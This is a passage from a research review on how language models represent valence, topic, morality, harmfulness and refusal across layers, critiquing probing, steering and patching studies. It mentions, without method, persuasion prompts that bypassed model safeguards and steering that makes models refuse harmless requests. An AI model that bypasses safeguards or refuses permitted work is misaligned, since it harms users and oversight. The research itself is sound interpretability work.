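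They also edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer. Across 652 facts, the tracing effect at layer 6, the editing method's default layer, had a correlation of −0.13 with editing success there. The correlation was close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

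The editing method had an average success score above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Choice of layer may also predict success so well largely because of failures at the last layer. The result still shows that an edit can succeed in a layer where tracing finds little of the fact. Tracing results were more closely related to editing success when Hase and colleagues made the editing task resemble the tracing task, but choice of layer remained a much better predictor.

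Later results vary by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the correlation across layers between tracing results and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Both models generate text by filling in blanks. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) searched for the best edit at each location and found that edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model. It concludes that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that its location encodes the behaviour.

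A valence direction computed from average activations is less flexible than an edit optimised for its effect, so its success is somewhat more informative. But successful steering at layer 14 shows only that later layers respond to the change, not that the model normally computes or stores valence there.

### Pain and pleasure choices in Gemma

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, measured decoding and steering in Gemma-2-9B. They asked the model to choose 1, 2 or 3, each worth that many points, and told it to maximise its points. In some prompts they told it that choosing 3 would also cause pain, and in others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. They gave the intensity of the pain or pleasure either as a number from 1 to 10 or in words such as "mild" and "excruciating".

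The model always chose 3 when the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, and never when the prompt attached a numerical level of pain to 3. It chose 2 in 98% of valid answers when the prompt attached a numerical level of pleasure to 2, but only once in 400 trials when the prompt described the pleasure in words.

Bianco and Shiller examined layers 0 to 15 of the model's 42 layers. The table shows the best results at the last token of the prompt.

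| What the probe predicts | Best score | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pain or pleasure, from activations | AUROC 1.00 | 0 |
| Pain or pleasure, from word counts alone | AUROC 0.741 | none |
| Numerical intensity of pain | 80.0% of variance | 15 |
| Numerical intensity of pleasure | 82.5% of variance | 10 |
| Intensity of pain in words | rank correlation 0.738 | 1 and 3 |
| Intensity of pleasure in words | rank correlation 0.857 | 9 |

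The perfect score at layer 0 is weak evidence that the model represents valence. Every pain prompt contains the word "pain" and every pleasure prompt contains "pleasure". Attention in the first layer can carry information about that word to the last token, where a probe can detect it. Checking only for the word "pain" would also score 1.00, so the word-count baseline of 0.741 understates how well the words alone separate the prompts. This baseline originally scored 0.259, which means it ranked the prompts mostly backwards, and Bianco and Shiller reversed the ranking to get 0.741.

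The results for intensity are stronger, because the word "pain" appears in both mild and severe cases and so can't distinguish them. But a probe could succeed by decoding the number in the prompt, and might do equally well on "you will receive 8 points". The researchers also fitted and scored their probes on the same prompts, so memorising may have raised the scores. They suggest training a direction on the numerical prompts and testing it on the verbal ones, which would show whether the two forms share a scale.

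Steering provides a different kind of evidence by showing that the model's choice responds to the direction. Bianco and Shiller measured the model's preference as the log-odds of "2" against "3", which averaged 1.25 without steering, or about 3.5 to 1 in favour of 2. The largest effects came from adding the pleasure-minus-pain direction to the output of attention at layer 14. Steering towards pleasure raised the log-odds by 2.00, to about 26 to 1 in favour of 2. Steering towards pain lowered them by 2.19, to about 2.6 to 1 in favour of 3. Bianco and Shiller call this layer late, but it is only about a third of the way through the model.

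Small doses had almost no effect, and in the residual stream at layer 13 the effect had the opposite sign. Removing the direction from the attention output at layer 14 did not change the choice, so the model doesn't seem to depend on the direction there.

The direction also confounds valence with number, because the pleasure prompts attach a consequence to 2 and the pain prompts attach one to 3. Subtracting their averages may give a direction that partly means "2, not 3", and adding it could then favour 2 even if valence had no effect. In a pain prompt, valence should have the opposite effect and move the model towards 3, because the consequence of choosing 3 would seem more pleasant. Bianco and Shiller averaged over pain and pleasure prompts, which hides the difference between these two effects. Attaching pain to 2 and pleasure to 3 in half the prompts would remove the number from the direction.

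### Two models with opposite profiles

A result about layers in one model may not apply to another. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) compared Apertus-8B, which has 32 layers, with Gemma-4-E4B, which has 42. Each model wrote nine stories for each of 171 emotions, then processed both its own stories and the other model's. At every layer, the researchers computed a vector for each emotion, found the direction along which the vectors varied most, and correlated the emotions' positions along it with human ratings of valence.

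| Layer | Apertus, own stories | Apertus, Gemma's stories | Gemma, Apertus's stories | Gemma, own stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 17 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 21 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 23 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 31 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

In Gemma, the correlation is high by layer 13 and drops sharply between layers 16 and 17. In Apertus, it stays near zero until the middle of the model and then rises sharply. Each model shows the same pattern with both sets of stories, so the pattern isn't due to the model's own writing.

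Gemma may still represent valence after the collapse. Suppose the emotion vectors at layer 16 have a variance of 4 along valence and 3 along an unrelated property, so valence is the direction of greatest variation. If the variance of the other property rises to 5 at the next layer, that property becomes the direction of greatest variation. The correlation between the top direction and valence then drops to about zero, even though the vectors vary along valence as much as before. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the overall arrangement of the emotions stayed similar through the collapse, and they infer that Gemma preserves the information. A valence probe at each layer would test this directly. They did no steering, so their results don't show where either model uses valence.

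Any claim about a "valence layer" therefore needs to specify the model and the measure. Sofroniew and colleagues studied Claude at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. At that depth in Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation is 0.02 for one set of stories and 0.10 for the other. But *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) reports correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 at the same relative depth in six models from the earlier Gemma 2 family.

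Hollowell also made the same measurement on each model's table of word vectors, before any layer had run. The correlation with valence was already 0.48 to 0.51, a baseline for how much comes from the words alone. The correlation with arousal was at most 0.18 and not significant. Any comparison of how early the two variables appear therefore favors valence, because it is easier to predict from individual words.

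Choosing a single layer can even create an apparent difference between models. In the smallest Gemma 2 base model, the correlation with arousal was 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18. The point two-thirds of the way through the model falls between these two layers. The largest base model's correlation was 0.17 higher than the smallest model's if layer 17 was used for the smallest model, but only 0.01 higher if layer 18 was used.

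### Harmfulness and refusal

Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones. To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected examples of both, along with harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. These unusual cases help separate harmfulness from refusal, just as happy funerals and sad weddings help separate valence from topic.

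The researchers compared two token positions at each layer. At the last token of the request, the activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn, they resembled those for accepted harmless requests. Refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. The activations therefore seem to group requests by harmfulness at the first position and by refusal at the second. This comparison is between positions rather than layers, but it uses the same requests and measure throughout.

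The activations at the later position might still represent harmfulness, if the model accepted harmful requests because it misjudged them as harmless. Zhao and colleagues tested this by steering. Adding either direction to a harmless request made models refuse it, so refusals alone couldn't be used to distinguish the two directions. The researchers then added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and asked for "Certainly" or "No". Models usually refuse harmful requests, but the correct answer for a harmful request was now "Certainly".

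Zhao and colleagues report that, for a request about making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction. The refusal direction favours "No" whatever the request. In a discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers agreed that this direction may trigger refusal words rather than a decision to decline. That explanation doesn't work for the harmfulness direction, which led to refusal in one task and "Certainly" in the other.

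The harmfulness signal also identified harmful requests that the models failed to refuse. In Qwen2, a detector based on this signal correctly classified 75% of the harmful prompts that had bypassed the model's safeguards through persuasion. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text, correctly classified 17.8%.

*HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions also diverge with depth. They were closely aligned in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B and furthest apart in its late layers, and the paper reports the same structure in five model families. However, specific words may still confound such results. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the identity of the instruction's last token explained the readings along a harmfulness direction in 71 of 75 training runs. Experimenters could control for this by ending harmful and harmless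 requests with the same word.

### Testing valence against topic across layers

To compare valence and topic across layers, an experimenter should measure both on the same texts, with the same kind of probe, the same amount of training data and the same number of categories. The crossed sentences about biopsies and job references suit this well because the experimenter can also measure wording on them. At every layer, one probe predicts whether the news is good, a second whether it concerns a biopsy or a reference, and a third whether the sentence contains "positive" or "negative". The sentences also need to be hard enough that scores vary between layers, since a curve that stays at 1.00 has no peak.

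Two separate peaks are not enough to show that the curves differ. Suppose valence accuracy is 90% at layer 8 and 91% at layer 12, while topic accuracy is 97% and 96%. The peaks are four layers apart, but a few texts could account for both differences. A better measure is the interaction between variable and layer,

$$I = \left[V(12)-V(8)\right]-\left[T(12)-T(8)\right],$$

where $V$ and $T$ are the accuracies for valence and topic. Here it is 2 percentage points. To estimate the uncertainty, the experimenter can repeatedly resample the texts and recompute all four accuracies from each new sample. Treating the layers as independent observations would exaggerate the evidence, because each layer inherits most of its activation from the one before. The experimenter should also choose the two layers on one set of texts and test the interaction on another, since picking the layers with the largest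 difference makes some interaction likely by chance.

Whether valence or topic accuracy improves more from one layer to another can depend on the scale of measurement. If valence accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and topic accuracy from 90% to 96%, valence improves more in percentage points (15 against 6), but topic improves more in log-odds (0.98 against 0.69). If valence accuracy rises while topic accuracy falls, they move in opposite directions on any scale where higher accuracy gets a higher score. Opposite changes are therefore much stronger evidence that the two variables change differently across layers than two accuracies that rise at different speeds.

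The same design can test whether the model uses valence and topic separately. At each layer, the experimenter removes the valence direction in one run and the topic direction in another, and each time asks the model both whether the news is good and what it is about. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) scores such experiments with an index that is positive only if removing each direction impairs the matching task more than the other task.

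Comparing an intervention's effects on two tasks is informative only if the model can do both tasks beforehand. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) tested whether models use the same internal value to report a colour and to apply a rule about it. In Qwen2.5-3B, one intervention changed the reported colour but not the conclusion drawn from it, and another did the reverse. The separation was less clean in Falcon3, and the test was uninterpretable in Pythia-2.8B because that model couldn't apply the rule even before the intervention. Likewise, if a model can't tell good news from bad in the crossed sentences, removing its valence direction can't show whether it represents valence separately from topic.

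## Is the variable valence, or something close to it?

A direction can pass every test that rules out topic and still represent something other than valence. Good news also tends to be exciting, to follow from decent conduct and to call for a cheerful reply. Researchers can separate valence from these other properties only by using cases where good news lacks them or bad news has them.

| Variable | A case where it disagrees with valence |
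|---|---|
| Arousal | "The garden is quiet and I slept well" is good but calm. |
| Moral approval | "Nobody ever found out that I stole the money" is good for the speaker but describes wrongdoing. |
| Agreement | A user asks whether a rejection is bad news, and the model should answer "yes". |
| Truth | "Smallpox killed millions of people" is true and bad. |
| Expected success | A model correctly reports how many people an earthquake killed. |
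| Tone of the coming reply | A user whose aunt is dying asks for a cheerful birthday card for her. |

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists face the same problem when they test whether a questionnaire measures anxiety rather than general unhappiness. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two requirements in 1959. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring one variable agree. Discriminant validity means that measurements of different variables agree much less, even when they use the same method.

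Suppose an experimenter measures valence and approval in a set of texts in two ways, first by taking readings along a direction for each variable and then by using the model's written ratings. The table shows hypothetical correlations for a model that represents the two variables separately and for one that represents both as a single variable.

| Pair of measurements | Two separate variables | One shared variable |
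|---|---|---|
| Valence readings and valence ratings | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Approval readings and approval ratings | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Valence readings and approval ratings | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Approval readings and valence ratings | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Valence readings and approval readings | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Valence ratings and approval ratings | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The convergent correlations, 0.75 and 0.72, are the same for both models, so an experimenter who reported only that the valence direction predicts valence ratings couldn't tell the models apart. But in the model with one shared variable, the valence direction predicts approval ratings almost as well (0.70), so there is no good reason to call it a valence direction. Similarly, a direction has to distinguish pain from sadness and fear to count as a pain direction.

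The result also depends on the texts. If valence and approval correlate at 0.8 in them, even perfect measurements of the two will correlate at 0.8. The set therefore needs some texts in which people benefit from doing wrong and some in which people are worse off for being kind.

Convergent evidence, meaning agreement between different measures, is the easier half of the evidence to collect. *AI Wellbeing*, for example, measures how good or bad things are for a model in several independent ways, and reports that the measures agree more as models get larger. But they could agree just as well if they all tracked approval instead of valence.

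### One axis for "good" and "true"

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* that models judge what is good and what is true along one dominant dimension. They call it the Valence-Assent Axis, where assent means the model's agreement with a claim.

The researchers gave Qwen2.5-14B 175 statements of opinion, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asked it to answer with either a letter (support or oppose) or a rating from 0 to 9. At each layer, they found the direction along which the activations at the last token varied most. The directions from the two formats were most alike at layer 28 of 48, with a correlation of 0.76. At that layer, the direction from the letter format accounted for 26.3% of the variance, and projections onto it had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's choices.

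They then steered the model along this direction on other tasks.

- Steering towards "support" made the model judge news headlines as more positive. This held in all eight models they tested.
- When the model chose between two words without any context, steering had a strong effect on pairs of opposite valence (a slope of 0.80) and no detectable effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana" (0.03).
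- Steering against the truth produced false reasoning to match. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h".

In the alphabet task, the model wrote its reasoning before its answer, so the vector did more than add a fixed bonus to one answer word. A preference for the first option listed could explain the letter answers for the headlines, where "positive" came first, but not the ratings, where the scale began at the negative end.

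The evidence that "good" and "true" share an axis is weaker than it looks. Lu and colleagues derived a valence axis from the model's judgements of single words, and a truth axis from its judgements of statements such as "'a' comes before 'b'". Readings along the original judgement axis correlated at 0.964 with readings along the valence axis and 0.995 with readings along the truth axis. But the original axis itself correlated at only 0.556 with the valence axis and 0.640 with the truth axis.

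Both sets of figures can be right because the readings came from texts in which only one thing varied. Suppose true and false statements differ along a direction $c$, so that $h = s\,c$ with $s=1$ for true statements and $s=-1$ for false ones. The readings along a judgement axis $j$ and a truth axis $t$ are

$$j\cdot h = s\,(j\cdot c), \qquad t\cdot h = s\,(t\cdot c).$$

If $j\cdot c$ is 0.1 and $t\cdot c$ is 1, the judgement axis picks up only a tenth of the signal, but the two readings still correlate perfectly. The high correlations therefore show that the judgement axis responds to truth when only truth varies and to word valence when only word valence varies, but not that the three axes are the same. Still, 0.556 is far more than two random directions would give, so the axes overlap.

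The overlap may come more from the model's own answers than from whether the statements are true. Gemma-2 9B got only 51% of the alphabet statements right, and readings along the axis predicted its own answers perfectly (an AUROC of 1.00) but the correct answers much less well (0.71). Asking the reversed question, "Is this bad news?", would help separate agreement from valence.

#### Does a shared axis count against separate valence?

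A shared axis counts against calling that axis valence. It doesn't show that the model has no separate valence variable. If the correlation of 0.556 is treated as a cosine, the valence axis splits into a part along the judgement axis and a part along a perpendicular direction $u$:

$$v = 0.556\,j + 0.831\,u.$$

About 31% of the squared length of $v$ lies along the shared axis. The part outside it, which accounts for the other 69%, could be valence itself or something specific to judging single words.

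Statements that vary truth and valence independently could settle this. "Vaccines have saved many lives" is true and good, and "Smallpox killed millions of people" is true and bad. "Nobody dies of malaria any more" is false and good, and "There is no vaccine for measles" is false and bad. An experimenter could remove $j$ and check whether readings along $u$ still separate the good statements from the bad ones. If steering along $u$ then changed whether the model called a statement good news but not whether the model called it true, valence would be separable from truth despite the shared axis. If no direction outside $j$ represented valence, the case for a single evaluative variable would be much stronger.

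### Moral, grammatical and economic value

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, used crossed texts to test whether models distinguish different kinds of "good". They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd. In one set of 68 texts, each sentence appeared in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. Another set of 68 included a background object at one of four price levels, such as a $25 or a $7,500 watch on a nurse's wrist. Human ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

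Many models mixed up moral, grammatical and economic value. In Qwen2.5 7B, ratings of morality correlated with ratings of grammar at 0.48 and with ratings of economic value at 0.73. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a faultless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77. It rated the grammar of a sentence about paying for clean water at 9.29, although that sentence, as printed, contains an error. Moral content affected the ratings of grammar and economic value, but grammatical errors and prices hardly affected the ratings of morality. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 kept all three kinds of value apart in their ratings.

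In some models, moral and economic ratings may be correlated because "value" in the question can also mean moral worth. When Cho and colleagues told the models to rate only what the object would cost to buy, the correlation in OLMo 3.1 32B fell from 0.89 to 0.01. In Qwen2.5 7B it fell only to 0.59.

Readings along different directions were also correlated, but the correlations varied in size and sign. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, readings along the morality and grammar directions correlated at 0.75. For morality and economic value, the correlation was 0.37 at layer 9 and −0.80 at layer 17.

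To test for a causal effect, Cho and colleagues reversed each activation's reading along the morality direction $d$, because setting it to zero hadn't worked reliably:

$$h \leftarrow h - 2\,(d\cdot h)\,d.$$

Reversing the morality reading at the best layer raised the correlation between Qwen's economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55, but had no effect on ratings of unrelated properties such as animal size. Moral information seems to influence the economic ratings, but simple interference doesn't predict this improvement. If a rating were the price plus a bonus for good conduct, the reversal would turn the bonus into an equal penalty, and the ratings would track prices no better than before.

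#### Morality or valence?

Good deeds are mostly pleasant to read about and bad deeds unpleasant, so valence might cause the whole effect. Cho and colleagues tested this with 17 morally neutral scenes, from the first warm day after winter to a rotting rat behind a cupboard, and crossed them with the same kinds of errors and prices. They ran the test on the 30 combinations of model and text set that had shown a significant effect of morality. The mean correlation was 0.28 for valence and 0.48 for morality, and valence had the smaller correlation in 27 of the 30.

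Valence had a significant effect in only one of 11 models for grammar, but in eight of 19 for economic value. In Qwen2.5 7B, valence correlated with economic ratings at 0.85, more strongly than morality did.

The comparison favours morality in two ways. First, the models were chosen because their morality correlations were significant, which tends to select correlations that chance has inflated. The valence correlations were not selected this way. Second, the neutral scenes are milder. A dead rat is far less unpleasant than an attack meant to kill as many people as possible, and a narrower range of valence would lower the correlation even if valence were the cause.

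A follow-up varied morality and valence at once by adding bad luck to good deeds and good luck to bad ones. In one pair of texts, a customer overpays a market trader. The trader who has had a terrible morning runs after him with the money, and the one who has had a very profitable morning keeps it. In Qwen2.5 7B, after adjustment for valence, morality still correlated with grammar ratings at 0.30 and with economic ratings at 0.46.

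Cho and colleagues conclude that the effect reflects moral value specifically. The follow-up supports an effect of morality beyond valence in this one model, but morality and valence still correlated at 0.57 and 0.67 in the new texts, based on ratings by another language model rather than by people. The valence tests also used only the models' written ratings, so they don't show how much valence the internal morality direction contains. Similarly, a valence direction built from stories in which decent people prosper may also contain morality.

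### Reward without emotional subject matter

Another way to exclude topic is to start from a task with no emotional content. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, models learned to move through a maze of emoji. Reaching a ruler brought a reward, reaching a card index brought a punishment, and receipts were neutral. The researchers then computed one vector from moves that led to reward and another from moves that led to punishment.

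Every move takes place in the same maze, so the vectors can't reflect a difference in topic, such as weddings versus funerals. The rewarded and punished emoji still differ, and a model might associate rulers with something pleasant. *How's it going*, a summary by the study's first author, reports that the effects persisted after the two were swapped. If the effects had come from the emoji themselves, the swap would have reversed them.

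The reward and punishment vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, but part of this follows from how the researchers computed them. Let $g$, $m$ and $p$ be the average activations for moves ending in reward, punishment and neither. The reward vector is

$$g-\tfrac12(m+p),$$

and the punishment vector swaps $g$ and $m$. If the three averages were equally far apart, these two vectors would already have a cosine of −0.5. The first author reports that the vectors were still nearly opposite when computed as $g-p$ and $m-p$. Equally spaced averages would then give a cosine of +0.5, so this is much better evidence that reward and punishment are opposite ends of one axis.

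The axis also had effects outside the maze. Emotion concepts lined up along it by valence, whereas vectors computed before the maze training showed little of this structure. The punishment vector made words for failure and impossibility more likely. Steering with it led models to describe themselves negatively, doubt their answers, backtrack and refuse requests, while steering with the reward vector had the opposite effects. These effects also appeared in models that had never trained on the maze.

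The axis may represent progress towards a goal rather than valence. Readings along the axis were higher for correct than for incorrect answers in mathematics and general knowledge, even among answers given with similar confidence. Since joy often follows success and despair often follows failure, an axis for success would also order many emotion words by valence. Grief would be a more useful test, because a friend's death is very bad but isn't a failed task. A correct answer about an earthquake's death toll would also be a useful test, because it should read high on an axis for success and low on an axis for the valence of the news.

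The first author also doubts that the models came to "like" the rewarded emoji outside the maze, though the study didn't test this rigorously. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* adds that the axis combines a model's detection of failure with its reactions to it, such as refusing harmless requests. Raising the reading on this axis might therefore improve the model's tone by making it worse at noticing its mistakes.

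### An axis for being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked directly for expected success, which they call "value" and define as the likelihood that a model's current approach will achieve its goal. They used 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. In the first paragraph after the assistant had found the rule, they subtracted the average activation before the dash from the average after it.

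The vector separated the two parts of new paragraphs with an AUROC above 0.95, including for rules it wasn't built from. This is weak evidence by itself, because the words after the dash always come later, so a vector that tracked only position would separate them too. Other tests avoid this problem. After Qwen3-8B answered a competition mathematics problem and was asked "Do you think your answer is correct?", the reading was higher on "yes" than on "no". The order reversed when the question said "incorrect". Readings were also higher for working code than for the same code with errors. Steering upwards made the model backtrack less and explain its code less, and steering downwards did the reverse.

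This vector resembles the maze axis, which also tracks correct answers and affects backtracking. Both come from feedback with little emotional content. There is better evidence that the maze axis represents valence, because it also orders emotion concepts and affects how positively a model describes itself. Extracting both vectors from the same model would show how similar they are.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether their axis measures how desirable something is. They trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", over a few others. The preferred word then had the highest reading in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%, but only when it appeared in the assistant's reply. Raising the reading of an option in the user's message didn't make the assistant choose it more often. They conclude that the axis reflects the assistant's confidence in what it is doing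 rather than the word's appeal.

By contrast, adding the "blissful" vector to the description of an activity made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to choose that activity. The comparison is loose because the models and choices differ. The test is still a good one, because adding a valence direction to an option should make the model more likely to choose it, while adding a confidence direction need not.

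### Whose valence is it?

The value axis concerns the assistant's own work, while Claude's emotion vectors aren't tied to any one character. Sofroniew and colleagues found that these vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current token and the text about to follow. They don't track a character's lasting state, though Claude can recover an earlier state by attending to earlier tokens.

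An emotion vector's reading depends on the token where the researcher takes it. Sofroniew and colleagues used 12 prompts that imply an emotion without naming it. Just before the assistant's reply, all 12 raised the "loving" reading, even the one about an eviction notice. The researchers connect this to the assistant's tendency to reply with empathy, so the vectors at that token reflect both the user's situation and the tone of the coming reply.

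A sentence with a winner and a loser would help separate a character's valence from the emotion of the moment. After "Anna won the final and Ben came last", a story might continue "Anna took the bus home. Ben took the train." If the model represents each character's outcome at the character's name, the reading should be higher at the second "Anna" than at the second "Ben", and swapping the names in the opening sentence should reverse the difference. If the vectors follow only the emotion relevant at each token, the readings should be positive at "won", negative at "last", and about the same at the two later names.

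Even a lasting mark might not be tied to a character. In Berg and Kaiser's experiments, the mark seemed to be tied to a place, and it also affected choices made for other people.

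## Does the good-news and bad-news experiment rule out topic?

The two sentences about a PhD programme come from an experiment that Venkatesh designed to separate valence from topic. Venkatesh concludes that the models encode valence as "a separable internal variable" and that the results rule out topic detection. The experiment has three parts: a test of the models' replies, a search for the layers that produce them, and steering.

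### Materials and score

Venkatesh tested the instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen2.5 3B on 100 sets of three texts. Each set has a piece of good news and a piece of bad news about academia, careers or personal life, plus a neutral baseline for both. The table shows three of the published sets.

| Neutral baseline | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| My contract renewal came through this week. | My contract was renewed with a significant pay increase. | My contract was not renewed and I was let go this week. |
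| I received my biopsy results from the clinic. | My biopsy results came back completely benign. | My biopsy results came back positive and I need further treatment. |
| I completed a long hiking trail in my region today. | I completed the hardest hiking trail in my region without stopping. | I gained back all the weight I had lost over six months. |

To score a text, Venkatesh looked at the probabilities the model gave to certain words as the next word of its reply. The score $s$ is the average log probability of a set of positive words, such as "congratulations", "happy" and "wonderful", minus the average for a set of negative words. The gap for a piece of news is

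$$g = s(\text{news}) - s(\text{neutral baseline}),$$

which should be positive for good news and negative for bad news. The average gap ran from 2.66 to 6.27 for good news and from −3.39 to −9.45 for bad news, depending on the model.

The six negative words were "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry". Only "sorry" suits a reply to bad news, so the score mostly compares warm replies with flat ones. A negative gap could mean that the model's replies have become sympathetic or just that they have stopped being enthusiastic. For this reason, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends checking the two sides of such a difference separately. Venkatesh repeated the measurement with two other sets of words, one including "unfortunately" and "sadly", and every average gap kept its sign. The models therefore respond differently to good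 and bad news whichever of the three sets is used.

### The flip test

A set "flips" if its good news has a positive gap and its bad news has a negative one. The flip rates were 69%, 80% and 85%. Venkatesh compares them with a chance level of 50%, reasoning that a model that recognised only topic would produce correlated gaps.

That chance level is wrong. If the two signs were independent coin tosses, the right combination would come up in $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=25\%$ of sets. A model that responded only to topic would give the same score to "accepted" and "rejected", so the two gaps would have the same sign and the flip rate would be 0%. A rate of 50% would require something unusual, such as a model whose two gaps always had opposite signs but in a random order.

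Correcting the chance level makes the result stronger evidence against topic. But the flip test adds almost nothing to a simpler result in the same paper, the share of texts whose gap had the correct sign. A set flips when both of its gaps have the correct sign, so if errors on good and bad news were independent, the flip rate would be the share correct for good news times the share correct for bad news.

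| Model | Good news correct | Bad news correct | Product | Flip rate | Lowest possible flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 79% | 88% | 69.5% | 69% | 67% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 92% | 86% | 79.1% | 80% | 78% |
| Qwen 3B | 89% | 95% | 84.6% | 85% | 84% |

The sign accuracies largely determine the flip rates in the last column. Llama got the sign wrong for 21 pieces of good news and 12 pieces of bad news, so at most 33 of the 100 sets could fail to flip. *Do LLMs Actually Feel Happy For You?*, Venkatesh's earlier write-up of the experiment with 50 sets and two models, reports flip rates of 70% and 84%, exactly the lowest that the sign accuracies allowed.

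The sign accuracies alone are enough to reject the topic explanation. If a model gives both pieces of news in a set the same gap, the sign of that gap can be correct for at most one of them. The model's two accuracies then can't add up to more than 100%, but Llama's add up to 167%.

This argument assumes that the good and bad news in a set share a topic, and in the hiking example they don't. A model could flip that set by responding warmly to hiking and coolly to weight gain. The paper includes only a few of its sets, so it isn't clear how many have this problem. But topic alone is unlikely to explain flip rates this high, because mismatches would have to be very common and the other published examples are much better matched.

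### Words pass the flip test too

Suppose a model adds 1 to the score for the word "accepted", subtracts 1 for "rejected" and ignores everything else. The gaps for the PhD sentences are then +1 and −1, so the set flips. A model with a long enough list of such words would flip every set without combining any words into a judgement about the outcome.

A keyword detector can flip sign even when the baseline stays fixed, although Venkatesh argues in the earlier write-up that it "would not cleanly flip". The baseline contains neither keyword, so the detector's score on it is constant, and the sign of the gap depends only on which keyword appears in the news. The biopsy set is a slightly harder case because "positive" appears in the bad news, but "benign" and "further treatment" still reveal the outcome.

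The flip test also involves no internal measurement, since Venkatesh calculated the gaps from the models' next-word probabilities on unmodified runs. A model could produce the flip rates in the table by first computing whether the news is good and then selecting a reply, or by linking each outcome word directly to a suitable reply. The test shows that the replies depend on something other than topic, but it can't show that this is an internal variable, let alone a separable one.

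### Early and late peaks

The evidence about the inside of the models comes from activation patching. Venkatesh copied activations from each piece of news into a run on its neutral baseline, one layer at a time, and recorded the layer where the patch changed the score most. That layer was typically 14% to 27% of the way through the model for bad news and 53% to 66% for good news.

The difference was highly significant in every model, although the two distributions overlap. The published test statistics imply that a randomly chosen piece of good news peaked later than a randomly chosen piece of bad news about 75% to 81% of the time, counting ties as half. Venkatesh also reports that the difference held within each of the three subject areas, but for careers in Qwen 3B it was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.069).

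Venkatesh infers that the models process negative and positive valence separately. The paper leaves out two details needed to judge whether the peaks support this, and it doesn't link to code that would supply them.

#### Which tokens did the patch replace?

The method description doesn't specify the token positions at which "the residual stream" is replaced at a layer. Replacing it at every position would have reproduced the full gap at every layer, so there would have been no real peak. The size of the peak effect would also have correlated very strongly with the gap for good news, but the reported correlations are only 0.11 to 0.37.

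The patches more likely covered one position at a time, as in the paper's heatmaps. If so, the location of a peak depends on the position as well as the layer. *Attribution Patching* describes the usual pattern with an example from GPT-2, where the model must work out who received a bag. In early layers, the patch that mattered was at the name that differed between the two texts, and after layers 7 and 8 it was at the final token.

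*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) notes that early patching at the differing tokens comes close to replacing the difference in the input. An early peak for bad news could therefore mean only that the patch inserted the word "rejected". Early patches are hard to interpret here because the news and the baseline don't match word for word. Venkatesh aligned the texts from the right, which puts "rejected" opposite "an" in "I just received an email about my PhD program today". An early patch at that position produces something like "I just received rejected email".

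#### Was the maximum signed?

Bad news lowers the score, so its patch effects should be negative. If the "maximum" was the largest signed value, the procedure would have picked the layer where bad news had the least effect. The invented numbers below illustrate this for a 16-layer model that treats good and bad news identically.

| Patch effect | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
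| Good news | +0.2 | +1.5 | +3.0 | +2.6 |
| Bad news | −0.2 | −1.5 | −3.0 | −2.6 |

The effect is strongest at layer 10 in both rows, but the largest signed value is at layer 10 for good news and layer 3 for bad news. These layers are 63% and 19% of the way through the model, inside the ranges that Venkatesh reports. Locating peaks by their signed maximum could therefore produce the whole difference between early and late peaks.

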